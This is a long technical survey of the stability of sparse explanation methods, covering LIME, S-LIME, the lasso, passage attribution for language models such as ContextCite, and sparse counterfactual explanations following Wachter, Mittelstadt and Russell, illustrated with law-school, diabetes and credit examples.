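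Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured this kind of variation by running LIME up to 100 times on the same case and counting how often it selected each feature. They named three sources of uncertainty: the random sampling, the choice of settings such as the number of copies and their spread, and differences between cases in how credible the model looks. They did not list selection at the cut-off, but they recorded only the top few features from each run, so their counts combine the effects of sampling and the cut-off.

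Their third source may have little to do with LIME. They trained a classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy on test data. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run, and for another it selected uninformative words. If the classifier relies on such words, a faithful explanation should include them. Zhang and colleagues counted all three words for the first post as meaningful, but Netcom was an internet provider and Sternlight the surname of a frequent poster, so these two words may be no better evidence than "Posting" and "Host" were in the LIME paper.

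Zhang and colleagues also found a case where LIME's explanations were stable. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, for two high-risk defendants. Zhang and colleagues considered these explanations trustworthy, but the repetition shows only that LIME explains the forest consistently. The forest could match COMPAS's scores while using different features from COMPAS.

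*S-LIME* reports more precise measurements, comparing lists by the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. The table gives the average over all pairs of 20 runs, for one tumour record with 30 features and one hospital patient at risk of sepsis. The black box was a random forest for the tumour and, for the patient, a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step.

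| Features in list | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Patient, LIME | Patient, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

For the tumour, LIME's lists of two and three features were the same in all 20 runs, but its lists of one, four and five were not. The score of 0.61 for a single feature would result if one feature came first in 15 runs and another in five. A shorter list is therefore not always more stable. Stability depends largely on whether the cut-off falls between two features with clearly different weights or two with nearly equal weights. The patient's record had 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 time points), and LIME was unstable on it at every list length. The score of 0.26 for lists of five means that two lists typically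 shared about two features.

Another test used a formula as the black box, so the true weights were known. Two of its five features had weights of 5.2 and 5. With 1,000 copies, LIME's lists of four features always included the other three, and their average score of 0.79 is what we would expect if LIME were equally likely to pick either of these two as the fourth.

S-LIME is a method for deciding how many copies to generate. Before each feature enters the lasso path, it compares the two leading candidates by their correlation with the part of the output not yet explained. It then estimates the probability that a fresh set of copies would reverse their order. If that probability is too high, it generates more copies and starts again. The number required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the candidates. In the example above, weights of 0.20 and 0.19 would require about 5,400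 copies at the 5% level. No number is enough for an exact tie, so the user has to set a maximum, which was 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the patient.

S-LIME's lists were much more stable than LIME's, but LIME used only 1,000 random copies in these tests. Some of the improvement, and perhaps most of it, came from S-LIME using more copies. *S-LIME* also describes other remedies. One averages the weights from several runs on an image. Another replaces the random copies with existing rows of training data, which removes the randomness but requires access to those data and works poorly when few rows are close to the case.

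None of these remedies makes an explanation more faithful to the black box. A list of five features out of 600 can be the same in every run and still describe the network badly. *S-LIME* warns that a linear model with a few features may not be suitable for a recurrent network.

### The width of the neighbourhood

Even with unlimited copies, an explanation depends on how far the copies spread from the case. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree used three features to split the cases into six groups, and within each group a particular set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME on one case from each group. For three of the six cases, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the groups and missed those that determine the label within the group. When they cut the spread of the copies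 to a tenth for one of these cases, LIME found the right three features.

The splitting features matter across the whole dataset and the others matter close to the case, so neither list is simply wrong. But a reader who sees only three feature names can't tell which scale they apply to. Zhang and colleagues advise users to choose the spread deliberately.

The same problem occurs with a single feature, where there is nothing to select. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) drew a wavy curve for a score that depends on one variable, and fitted straight lines around the same point over ranges of different widths. One line rises and another falls, so a person would get opposite advice on whether to increase or reduce the variable, depending on the range used.

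They then supposed that the person wants a score of −10 or lower. One of the lines predicts this score at a value of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two others are flat and never reach −10. A fourth reaches it near 0.9, where the curve has a local peak. The true score does fall to −10 at 2.15. Wachter and colleagues invented this curve to make their point, so it doesn't show how often real models behave this way. They also acknowledged that a local line and a counterfactual explanation answer different questions. Still, the example shows that extra copies or a larger K cannot solve the problem of width.

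Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied the effect of width mathematically in *Explaining the Explainer*. They analysed LIME for tabular data, where each surrogate feature records whether a value falls in the same quarter of the data as the case being explained. They assumed a linear black box and normally distributed copies, and left out the limit on the number of features.

Some of their results are reassuring. The surrogate's weights converge as the number of copies n grows, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Each weight is proportional to the black box's slope for that feature, so features that the black box doesn't use get weights close to zero. In one test with ten features, the black box was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and LIME gave clearly nonzero weights only to x₁ and x₂.

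The two weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes were equally steep. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation.

This can happen because each weight is the slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's average value in the copies that fall in the same quarter as the case and its average in the other copies. The width affects both averages. For example, suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the case has a value of 0.6, in the quarter that runs from 0 to 0.67. The weighted copies are centred between 0 and 0.6, closer to 0.6 if the width is small. At a width of about 0.88, the centre is in the middle of the quarter. The copies above and below the quarter then balance, so the two averages are equal and the feature gets a weight of zero however steep its slope is. At smaller widths, the weight has the opposite sign from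 the slope.

Garreau and von Luxburg measured distance between the feature values themselves. By default, the package compares only the zeros and ones that record which quarters match. They expected the two distances to behave the same way, but for a linear black box they don't. With the default distance, the width affects how much weight the copies outside the quarter get but not their average value, so it can't reduce a feature's coefficient to zero.

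They also proved that the surrogate generally gives the wrong output for the case being explained, even with unlimited copies and every feature included. The error arises because the surrogate is given only the quarter each value falls in, not its position within that quarter, whereas the error in the four-word example came from leaving words out.

Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that with enough perturbed copies of the input, the explanation "will not jump from one feature to the other". This holds for the full set of weights, but not necessarily for a short list of the top features. If two features have equal true weights, their estimates converge on the same number, but their order still varies at random, so a list with room for only one of them can change from run to run.

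### A theorem about sparse algorithms

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that sparsity and stability conflict in general. They use uniform stability, which limits how much removing any one row of training data can change an algorithm's error on any case, for every possible dataset. This limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rows for regression with a squared penalty, but does not shrink for the lasso.

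The proof uses two identical features. Suppose the lasso would give a single feature a weight of 2.9, and the dataset contains this feature twice, in a left and a right column. One more row is then added, with a left value of 0, a right value of 1 and an outcome of 0. The lasso puts the whole 2.9 on the left column, because this predicts the new row's outcome exactly. If that row is removed, the columns are identical again, and the lasso could equally well put the whole 2.9 on the right column. That would change its prediction for the removed row from 0 to 2.9, even if the dataset has a million other rows. A squared penalty would divide the weight between the columns, and one row among a million would barely change the division.

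This argument applies only to an algorithm that can give all the weight to one of two identical features, and whose solution stays the same when someone adds a row it already fits perfectly. It also assumes the least favourable dataset and, among the equally good solutions for that dataset, the least favourable one.

LIME's situation is less extreme than that worst case. It creates its own data, and across thousands of random copies of a text, no two words will appear in exactly the same copies. Removing one copy out of 5,000 would rarely change anything. The theorem also concerns errors in prediction, whereas users of LIME care about which features it names. In the four-word example, swapping B for C changes the explanation but not the average error. S-LIME produced the same list of four features for the tumour in all 20 runs, so limiting the number of features does not rule out repeatable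 explanations. The theorem does help explain why near-ties are a problem, since LIME, like the lasso in the proof, has to choose one of two features that would do equally well.

Other theoretical work also traces the problem to the choice of features. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) analyses stability under a hard limit of K features, first for one fixed set of K features and then for all possible sets. *When can you trust feature selection?* (2023) gives an algorithm that reads the data at increasing precision until the remaining error is too small to change which features the lasso selects. It would never stop at an exact tie, for much the same reason that S-LIME needs a maximum.

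Adding noise can make the lasso stable in a weaker sense. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) proves this for a randomised lasso, though the noise makes the fit somewhat worse. This stability is useful for statisticians who want valid tests after selecting features. It would not help a reader of LIME's explanations, because only the probabilities of the possible feature lists stay steady, and the list itself can still differ from run to run.

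### Sparse surrogates for language models

When a language model answers a question from documents in its prompt, a user may want to know which passages the answer depends on. *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, finds them with a sparse linear surrogate similar to LIME's. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), which presents faster ways to estimate the effect of removing each passage, ContextCite deletes random sets of passages, runs the model once on each shortened prompt, and records the probability of the original answer. It then fits a lasso to these results and uses each passage's weight as its score.

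The surrogate predicts the logit, the logarithm of the odds, rather than the probability itself. Any logit converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so this surrogate can't produce an impossible probability such as the 1.1 that LIME's linear model gave for the post containing "Host" and "Posting".

ContextCite also uses the L1 penalty mainly to reduce the number of model runs, whereas LIME limits the number of features for the reader's sake. With 100 passages, least squares needs at least 101 runs to determine all the weights and the constant. If only a few passages matter, the lasso can work with fewer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives this reason for using the lasso to score individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

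That paper sets the penalty strength to 0.01, which is weak. If each token has an even chance of being deleted, then over many runs the penalty moves every weight about 0.04 toward zero. By comparison, doubling the odds of an answer raises its logit by 0.69. The explanation may therefore have many nonzero weights, and anyone who wants a short list still has to remove some of them.

All of this depends on whether language models rely on only a few passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 examples from a collection of news articles and 1,000 from a collection of questions. They split each response into sentences, removed the passages one at a time, and counted a passage as relevant to a sentence if removing it changed the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. Usually only a few passages were relevant to a sentence, and the lasso surrogate became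 accurate after a small number of runs.

The factor of two is a stricter test for short answers than for long ones. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an average change of about 2% per token is enough to double or halve the probability of a 30-token sentence. In a one-token answer, that single token's probability has to double or halve. Passages should therefore count as relevant more easily when the sentence is long, which makes the small counts more convincing.

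On the other hand, removing passages one at a time can miss two that state the same fact, because one of them always remains. Deleting single words misses "Host" and "Posting" for the same reason. A surrogate fitted to random deletions can give weight to both passages. Its weights can therefore differ a lot from the effect of removing a single passage, although *AttriBoT* describes them as approximating that effect.

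A linear surrogate also cannot express that two passages are interchangeable. In the example with "Host" and "Posting", where either word was enough for the high output, the best linear surrogate explains two thirds of the variance over the four equally common combinations. Adding a term for the presence of both words explains the rest. But a prompt with 100 passages has 4,950 possible pairs and far more groups of three or more, so a method that includes such interactions has to assume that only a few of them matter.

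Two methods from 2025, SPEX and ProxySPEX, make this assumption. SPEX uses a sparse Fourier transform, which splits the model's output into one term for each group of inputs and searches for the few large terms without computing them all. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It also relies on the tendency of strong interactions among several inputs to come with strong effects among smaller groups of the same inputs.

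Both methods test for sparsity by using a few terms to predict the language model's output for new random deletions. This is a better test than removing passages one at a time, because the predictions would be poor if the output depended on many small interactions. But it measures accuracy on prompts with much of their text missing, so we may learn little from it about how the model responds to the complete prompt.

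## Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell: counterfactuals that change few variables

Someone who is refused a loan may only want to know what would have got her the loan, and may not need to know how the bank's model works. Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 that organisations tell people this directly, in an article that the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published in 2018. In their example, an applicant learns that the bank refused her the loan because her income was £30,000 and would have offered it if her income had been £45,000. They call such a statement a counterfactual explanation.

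A counterfactual explanation holds fixed every variable it does not name, and it doesn't describe the model's weights or rules. In an earlier version of the idea, Martens and Provost looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it "adult". Their method could only remove words, whereas the one Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 also handles variables such as income that can take any value in a range.

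Wachter and colleagues took the idea behind counterfactual explanations from philosophical work on knowledge. They argue that if someone would stop believing p when q became false, then q explains the belief. The belief can still be mistaken. If a man trusts a stranger because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains his trust, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes what a model's score depends on, which may differ from what matters in the world.

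This method makes the change to the inputs sparse and leaves the model as dense as it was. If the bank's model uses ten variables, the change from the applicant's real record to the altered one is a list of ten numbers, nine of them zero and one 15,000. Unlike LIME, the method uses no surrogate, so anyone who can run the model can enter the altered record and check the result. For this reason Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, describe counterfactuals as always truthful about the model. However, each counterfactual gives the model's output at only one new point.

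### The objective and the search

When engineers train a model, they hold the data fixed and adjust the weights. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data. They state the problem as:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered version, f is the model and y′ is the score the person wants. The first term is λ times the squared gap between f(x′) and y′. The second is the distance between x′ and x. If any gap remains, increasing λ increases the total without limit, so the maximum over λ is infinite. The maximum is finite only when f(x′) equals y′, so minimizing over x′ gives the closest point to x that receives the desired score.

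The search starts with some value of λ, finds the best x′, raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, an algorithm commonly used to train neural networks, which follows the slope of the objective downhill. It can stop in a dip that is not the lowest, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggested that the other dips could supply alternative explanations.

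The method doesn't always reach the target. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports one dataset on which tuning helped but the search could still get stuck. Russell, who co-wrote the original proposal, described another problem in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019). The score has to match the target very closely, which requires a large λ, but a large λ gives the objective a deep, narrow valley that is hard to descend. For linear models, he replaced this search with an exact integer solver.

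### Dividing by the median absolute deviation

Image researchers already used similar searches to find adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that make a classifier mislabel a picture. Wachter and colleagues observed that most of these methods change a great many variables slightly, and that a person could not make sense of the result. They therefore chose a different distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

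The distance is the L1 norm of the change, with the change in each variable divided by that variable's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the absolute differences between each person's value and the variable's median over the dataset. Suppose five people earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000, the differences are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000, and the MAD is £10,000. Raising an income from £30,000 to £45,000 then adds 1.5 to the distance. The standard deviation of these incomes is about £69,000, almost entirely because of the one high earner. If we divided by it instead, the same raise would add only about 0.2.

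Dividing by the MAD lets a variable that differs widely between people change more for the same increase in distance. It also removes the effect of units, so the distance is the same whether income is recorded in pounds or in thousands of pounds. *CERTIFAI* (2019) notes the practical drawback that computing the MAD requires the training data. *GradCFA* (2026) still uses the measure, along with a separate count of the variables that change.

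### Why this distance changes few variables

Suppose a model's score is twice the first variable plus the second, both variables have a MAD of 1, and a person's score has to rise by 4. Raising the first variable by one unit adds 2 to the score and raising the second by one unit adds 1, but both steps add the same amount to the L1 distance. The solution with the smallest L1 distance is therefore to raise the first variable by 2 and leave the second unchanged.

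Squared distance gives a different answer, for the same reason that ridge regression sets no coefficients to zero. The first tiny change to a variable adds almost nothing to the squared distance, so changing both variables always gives a smaller total than changing only one. The total is smallest when the changes are proportional to the weights, which here means changes of 1.6 and 0.8.

| Solution | First variable | Second variable | L1 distance | Squared distance |
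|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the first | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Change only the second | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Change both | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

With more variables and unequal MADs, the L1 solution changes the variable with the largest product of weight and MAD. If the second variable in the example had a MAD of 3, its product would be 3, compared with 2 for the first, so the solution would raise the second variable by 4. If two variables tie for the largest product, changing either one or dividing the change between them gives the same distance.

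For a linear score with no limits on the variables, minimizing the L1 distance therefore requires changing only one variable, the fewest possible. With limits, the L1 solution can change more variables than necessary. Suppose the first variable can rise by at most 1.5. The L1 solution raises it by 1.5 and the second by 1, for a distance of 2.5, although raising the second alone by 4 would also have been enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some methods minimize the number of changes and others the total distance.

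Russell explained a logistic regression trained on the real records of people with home-equity credit lines. For one applicant with a bad rating, the closest counterfactual changed two variables, requiring a record with no late payments and 24 months instead of none since the last credit inquiry. A counterfactual further down the applicant's list changed only one variable, raising the average age of the accounts from 78 months to 298. Russell's solver was exact, so a failed search cannot explain why the closest counterfactual changed two variables when one was enough.

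*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) applies the same reasoning to adversarial images. The method treats the boundary between two labels as locally flat, moves the input with the largest weight, and turns to another input only when that one reaches its limit. An L1 method that ignored these limits fooled an image classifier almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new pixel values were impossible, because the L1 norm concentrates the whole change in a few variables, which then have to move a long way. Clipping these values to the valid range reduced the success rate to 13%.

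### When the median absolute deviation is zero

Dividing by the MAD fails for variables with only two values. Suppose a variable is 0 for 94 of 100 students and 1 for the other six. The median is 0, and 94 of the 100 absolute differences from it are 0, so the MAD is 0 too. Any change to the variable would then count as infinitely large. Russell and *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) both point this out. The same happens with any variable for which more than half of the people share one value, such as the number of past bankruptcies.

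If the variable is race, this is serious because no explanation could include it, however biased the model was. Wachter and colleagues printed explanations that change race, so they must have divided it by something other than its MAD, but they did not report what. In his later paper, Russell used the standard deviation for such variables, rescaled to be comparable with the MAD of the others. In the law-school data that both papers use, 6% of the students are Black, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. For a bell-shaped variable, the MAD is about two thirds of the standard deviation, so on that scale a change of race counts about as much as moving an exam score by six MADs.

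Mothilal and colleagues avoid the division for categorical variables by adding 1 for each that changes and 0 for each that stays the same.

### Five law students and three distances

Wachter and colleagues first tested their method on a neural network that predicts law students' average grade in their first year. Its inputs are the student's earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law-school entrance exam (LSAT), and their race, coded 0 for white and 1 for Black. Fairness researchers often use these data because models trained on them tend to be biased against Black students. Wachter and colleagues report 941 weights, which fits three hidden layers of 20 units, but they describe two such layers, which would have only 521. A network of either size is far too large for anyone to understand by reading its weights.

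For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an exactly average grade, a score of 0. At first the search treated race as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They then ran the search twice for each student, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result, which had race set to white in every case. The table gives the GPA and LSAT score in these results.

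| Student | Real data | Squared distance | Squared distance, rescaled | L1 distance, divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 (white) | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 (Black) | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4 (Black) | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 (white) | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

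With plain squared distance, a change of one grade point counts the same as a change of one exam point, although grades cover a much narrower range. The search therefore mostly changes the GPA and produces impossible GPAs such as 8.4 and −1.6. Rescaling by the standard deviation fixes this, but the GPA and exam score both still change for every student. With the L1 distance, the GPA stays the same for all five students, at least to the one decimal place shown in the published table.

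On average, the L1 explanations change 1.4 of the three variables, and the rescaled squared ones change 2.4. In the L1 explanations, the exam score has to move at most 0.8 points further to make up for the unchanged GPA. The L1 version divides by the MAD and the squared version by the standard deviation, but the shorter explanations come from the L1 norm rather than the scaling. Under squared distance, the GPA would have changed at any scale, because the first tiny change adds almost nothing to the distance.

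Students 1 and 2 had predictions above the average, so their explanations give how far their exam scores could have fallen before the prediction became average. For students 3 and 4, both Black, the explanations change two variables. Student 3 would have received an average prediction if she had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. This is evidence of bias, but it is useless as advice. She would presumably want to know what exam score she needs as a Black student. The run with race fixed at 1 computes that score, but the procedure discards it because the other run found a closer counterfactual.

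Running the search once for every combination of categories quickly becomes impractical. Russell estimated that the credit data would need about four million runs per person.

### Three diabetes predictions

The other test used medical records of women of Pima heritage. A similar network took eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returned a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to differ for a woman's score to be 0.5. They used the L1 distance and kept every variable within its range in the training data.

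Wachter and colleagues printed three explanations. The first woman would have scored 0.51 with an insulin level of 154.3, the second with an insulin level of 169.5, and the third with a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. Each explanation changes one or two of the eight variables. They wrote that this was typical but gave no average over the dataset, so these three cases are the only evidence for it. They also left out the women's real values, so a reader cannot tell how large the changes are or whether the insulin levels would have to rise or fall.

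All three scores are 0.51, although the target was 0.5. We would expect a small gap when the search stops at a finite λ. In the two-variable example above, the score had to rise by 4, and it falls short by 0.25 when λ = 1 and by 0.025 when λ = 10. If the women started above 0.5 and a clinic counted any score above 0.5 as high risk, all three would still be high risk after the changes.

### How sparse the results are in practice

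The two-variable derivation assumes that the search finds the exact minimum. Under the L1 norm, this minimum usually lies at a kink in the objective, where some variables have exactly their original values. An algorithm that moves in small steps can easily jump back and forth across a kink without landing on it. In Wachter and colleagues' version, the search also starts from random values, so it has to return nearly every variable to its original value.

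Their own law-school results show a sign of this problem. For student 5, the run that treated race as an ordinary number ended with an exam score of 35.8 and race at 0.1. The run with race fixed at 0 ended with a score of 34.9, so both values were closer to the student's real data. If both runs hit the target equally well, the first missed the minimum and changed race unnecessarily.

In *CARLA*, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens. They ran a version of the method with a plain L1 norm and gradient descent, then reset each changed variable in every counterfactual to its original value, one at a time. They counted a change as redundant if the model still gave the desired outcome without it.

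| Dataset | Inputs | Redundant changes, neural network | Redundant changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 11 | 6.56 | 6.12 |
| Income | 20 | 4.45 | 1.67 |

The results for logistic regression are the most informative because its score is linear, so changing one variable should usually be enough. On the credit data, however, the search made about six unnecessary changes per person. Limits on the variables cannot explain changes that have no effect. The L1 norm has a sparse solution here, but the search fails to find it. For the neural network on the income data, the search also failed to produce the desired outcome for half of the people.

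Other benchmarks are more favourable to the method. On artificial data in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), it compared well with several newer methods on sparsity. Some comparisons use the same name for a different method. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a "Wachter-style" method changed about 62 features on average, and attributes this to the lack of a sparsity constraint. But that version uses squared distance, which Wachter and colleagues had rejected partly because it changes so many variables.

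One simple repair, from Mothilal and colleagues, is to reset small changes to numerical variables after the search, one by one, for as long as the model still gives the desired decision. Another, from *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lp-Bounded Model Change* (2025), is to count a variable as changed only if it has moved by more than a set threshold. This gives a fairer count, but if an explanation leaves out the tiny changes, someone has to check that the remaining ones are still enough to produce the desired decision.

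### The benefits that Wachter and colleagues claimed

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. They argued that an explanation that changes only a few variables is much easier to communicate and understand. They noted that people can keep only about seven items in working memory, whereas a modern neural network may have more than ten million parameters. They did not test any explanations on people. Russell cites a 2018 experiment by Binns and colleagues in which users preferred counterfactual explanations to explanations based on similar cases, but we can't infer from that preference how long an explanation should be.

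The case for sparse counterfactuals is stronger when people use them to contest decisions, because it depends less on psychology. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data about a person, who cannot know which of them affected the decision. A sparse counterfactual identifies a few that did, so the person can check those for errors. One applicant in Russell's credit data would have been rated "good" if an external risk estimate had been 72 instead of −9, the code for a missing record. The applicant could then ask the lender for the missing record. A list of six needless changes would do harm here, because the person would have to check data that made no difference.

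People can also use a counterfactual to decide whether to apply again, for example after a pay rise. Wachter and colleagues suggested that an organisation could agree by contract to give the person the better outcome if they meet the stated terms within a set time. Without such an agreement, the advice is reliable only while the model stays the same.

Finally, the organisation can provide a counterfactual without publishing its model or anyone else's data. Wachter and colleagues expected this to make companies more willing to explain their decisions, and thought the risk to trade secrets would be small with a reasonable limit on the number of explanations. Whoever runs the search still needs access to the model, and ideally to its gradients. If the organisation computes the explanation later, it has to keep a copy of the model as it was on the day of the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed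 letting outside auditors request counterfactuals through a software interface.

### The limits that they acknowledged

Wachter and colleagues called counterfactuals a minimal form of explanation and wrote that they may not be enough where it is important to understand how a system works. They also warned that a single counterfactual may rest on correct facts that the person cannot change, even if another route to a better outcome exists. They proposed offering several different counterfactuals, which gives up some of the brevity that the L1 norm was meant to achieve. Russell later generated full lists for the credit data and found that the early entries were short but a complete list could be overwhelming. One of the last entries changed 13 variables.

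The method also treats each variable as if it could change alone. But a person may earn more because they changed careers, and the new job may affect the score too. Wachter and colleagues considered accurate causal models too difficult to build and to explain to the public. They defended their simpler assumption for one use, finding errors in the data. If errors in different variables are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, the closest counterfactual under the L1 norm is also the most probable set of errors that could have changed the outcome. This requires the typical error in each variable to be proportional to that variable's MAD, which they did not check.

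The most important limit concerns the use of counterfactuals as evidence of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues argue that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. Changing race adds to the distance, so the closest counterfactual would include that change only if it helped change the model's output. This holds for an exact minimum, but a poor search can leave in changes that have no effect. An auditor should therefore set race back to its original value and run the model again before drawing any conclusion.

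Even with a perfect search, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to reach the other outcome. The explanations for the three white students mention only the exam score, but the same network's explanations for the two Black students include "and you were 'white'". Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals cannot provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias.

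Russell's later paper shows that a single explanation can easily miss such a bias. He trained a logistic regression on the same data and searched for several different counterfactuals for each of the five students. The search found three for student 1, two for student 2, and one each for students 3, 4 and 5. For students 1 and 2, the closest counterfactual again changed only the exam score. But both lists also contained one that changed only race, and being Black was enough to move each student's prediction from above average to below. These counterfactuals came last on both lists because so few students in the data were Black that the distance measure heavily penalized changes of race. Russell added that if the original network had been slightly less biased, the 2017 method might never have revealed the bias.

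## Whether the fewest changes make the best counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues expected people to understand a counterfactual more easily if it changes only a few variables. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, agreed, but pointed out that nobody in the field had specifically tested this psychological claim. Researchers usually justify it by the limits of working memory. Keane and Smyth preferred to argue from experiments showing that when people learn to sort unfamiliar items into categories, they prefer items that differ in a single feature, unless they already know that some features depend on others. Keane and Smyth therefore called a counterfactual good if it changes one or two features and bad if it changes more.

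Their example is an app that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. A man who weighs 80 kg has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. In the good counterfactual, he drinks the same amount over an hour and a half. In the bad one, he is a woman who has eaten a full meal and drunk 6.5 units over three hours. The first is clearly more useful, but it is also closer to the facts and requires nothing impossible. To find out whether having fewer changes helps in itself, we would have to compare equally realistic counterfactuals that differ only in the number of changes.

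### Cases that could not exist

A counterfactual that changes one variable and keeps the rest can describe an impossible person. Sun, Wang and Rudin, in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, give the example of a model that refuses a loan to a 21-year-old with a 3-year credit history. The model would approve the loan if only the length of that history changed, to 15 years, but the applicant would then have had credit since the age of six.

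In images, a sparse change may mean nothing to a person. In *S-CFE*, Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show this with a handwritten 9 that they want a classifier to label as a 4. When they limited only the number of altered pixels, the result resembled an adversarial perturbation. When they required only that the image be typical of 4s, the search altered many more pixels and the result still looked unrealistic. With both requirements, changing a few pixels made the 9 look like a 4.

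Keane and Smyth checked how often sparse counterfactuals occur among real cases. In 20 standard datasets, they paired cases from different classes and counted the features that differed. In nearly all the datasets, fewer than 1% of pairs differed in only one or two features. They counted numerical values as different unless they matched exactly, but the share was still very low in most datasets when they allowed a 1% tolerance.

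This share understates how many cases have a good counterfactual, because each case needs only one partner. In the alcohol data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs is 285,000, an average of about 60 partners for each of the 9,291 cases. But in a set of German credit records, the share rounds to zero, so most of the 914 applicants have no such partner. For them, any counterfactual with one or two changes has to be an invented case.

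Keane and Smyth's solution, described in *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021), starts from the good pairs that do exist. The method finds the real case most similar to the applicant's that has a good counterfactual in the data, and identifies the one or two features on which that case and its counterfactual differ. It copies the counterfactual's values for those features into the applicant's record, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the model's prediction changes. A 21-year-old is then unlikely to get a 15-year credit history, because that value would have to come from someone who matches a similar applicant in almost everything else.

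### Variables that people cannot change, or cannot change alone

DiCE, software by Mothilal and colleagues, lets the user hold variables fixed in a counterfactual or restrict their ranges, for example by ruling out incomes above 200,000. Because each limit applies to only one variable, these limits would not prevent a counterfactual in which a person has a higher degree but is younger than before. Mothilal and colleagues remove such results afterwards, using causal constraints that someone has to supply.

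*From Facts to Foils* (2025), which designs explanations for smart homes and similar environments, puts the user's control before brevity. Its method generally discards changes that nobody can make, such as a change in the weather. If a user cannot make a change directly, the method checks whether the user controls the conditions that would bring it about. After these checks, it ranks the remaining candidates on several criteria.

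Even a feasible change may not be worth making. Sadiku and colleagues note that altering a patient's symptoms may change a predicted COVID-19 diagnosis without changing the infection. They acknowledge that their method guides people toward simple changes that produce the desired prediction but may not improve the real situation.

### Several answers instead of one: DiCE

Often several counterfactuals are equally short, and a program that returns only one has made an arbitrary choice. DiCE generates a set of k counterfactuals together by minimizing the following total:

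average prediction loss + λ₁ × average distance from the person's data − λ₂ × diversity

The prediction loss falls to zero once the model gives the desired outcome a high enough probability, about 0.73 in the formula that Mothilal and colleagues print. The loss therefore favors counterfactuals somewhat past the boundary at 0.5, which are safer but require larger changes.

DiCE measures the diversity of k counterfactuals by the determinant of a k-by-k table. Each entry is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between a pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are one unit apart and 0.94 if they are three units apart. The measure therefore penalizes near-duplicates heavily but rises little once counterfactuals are far apart.

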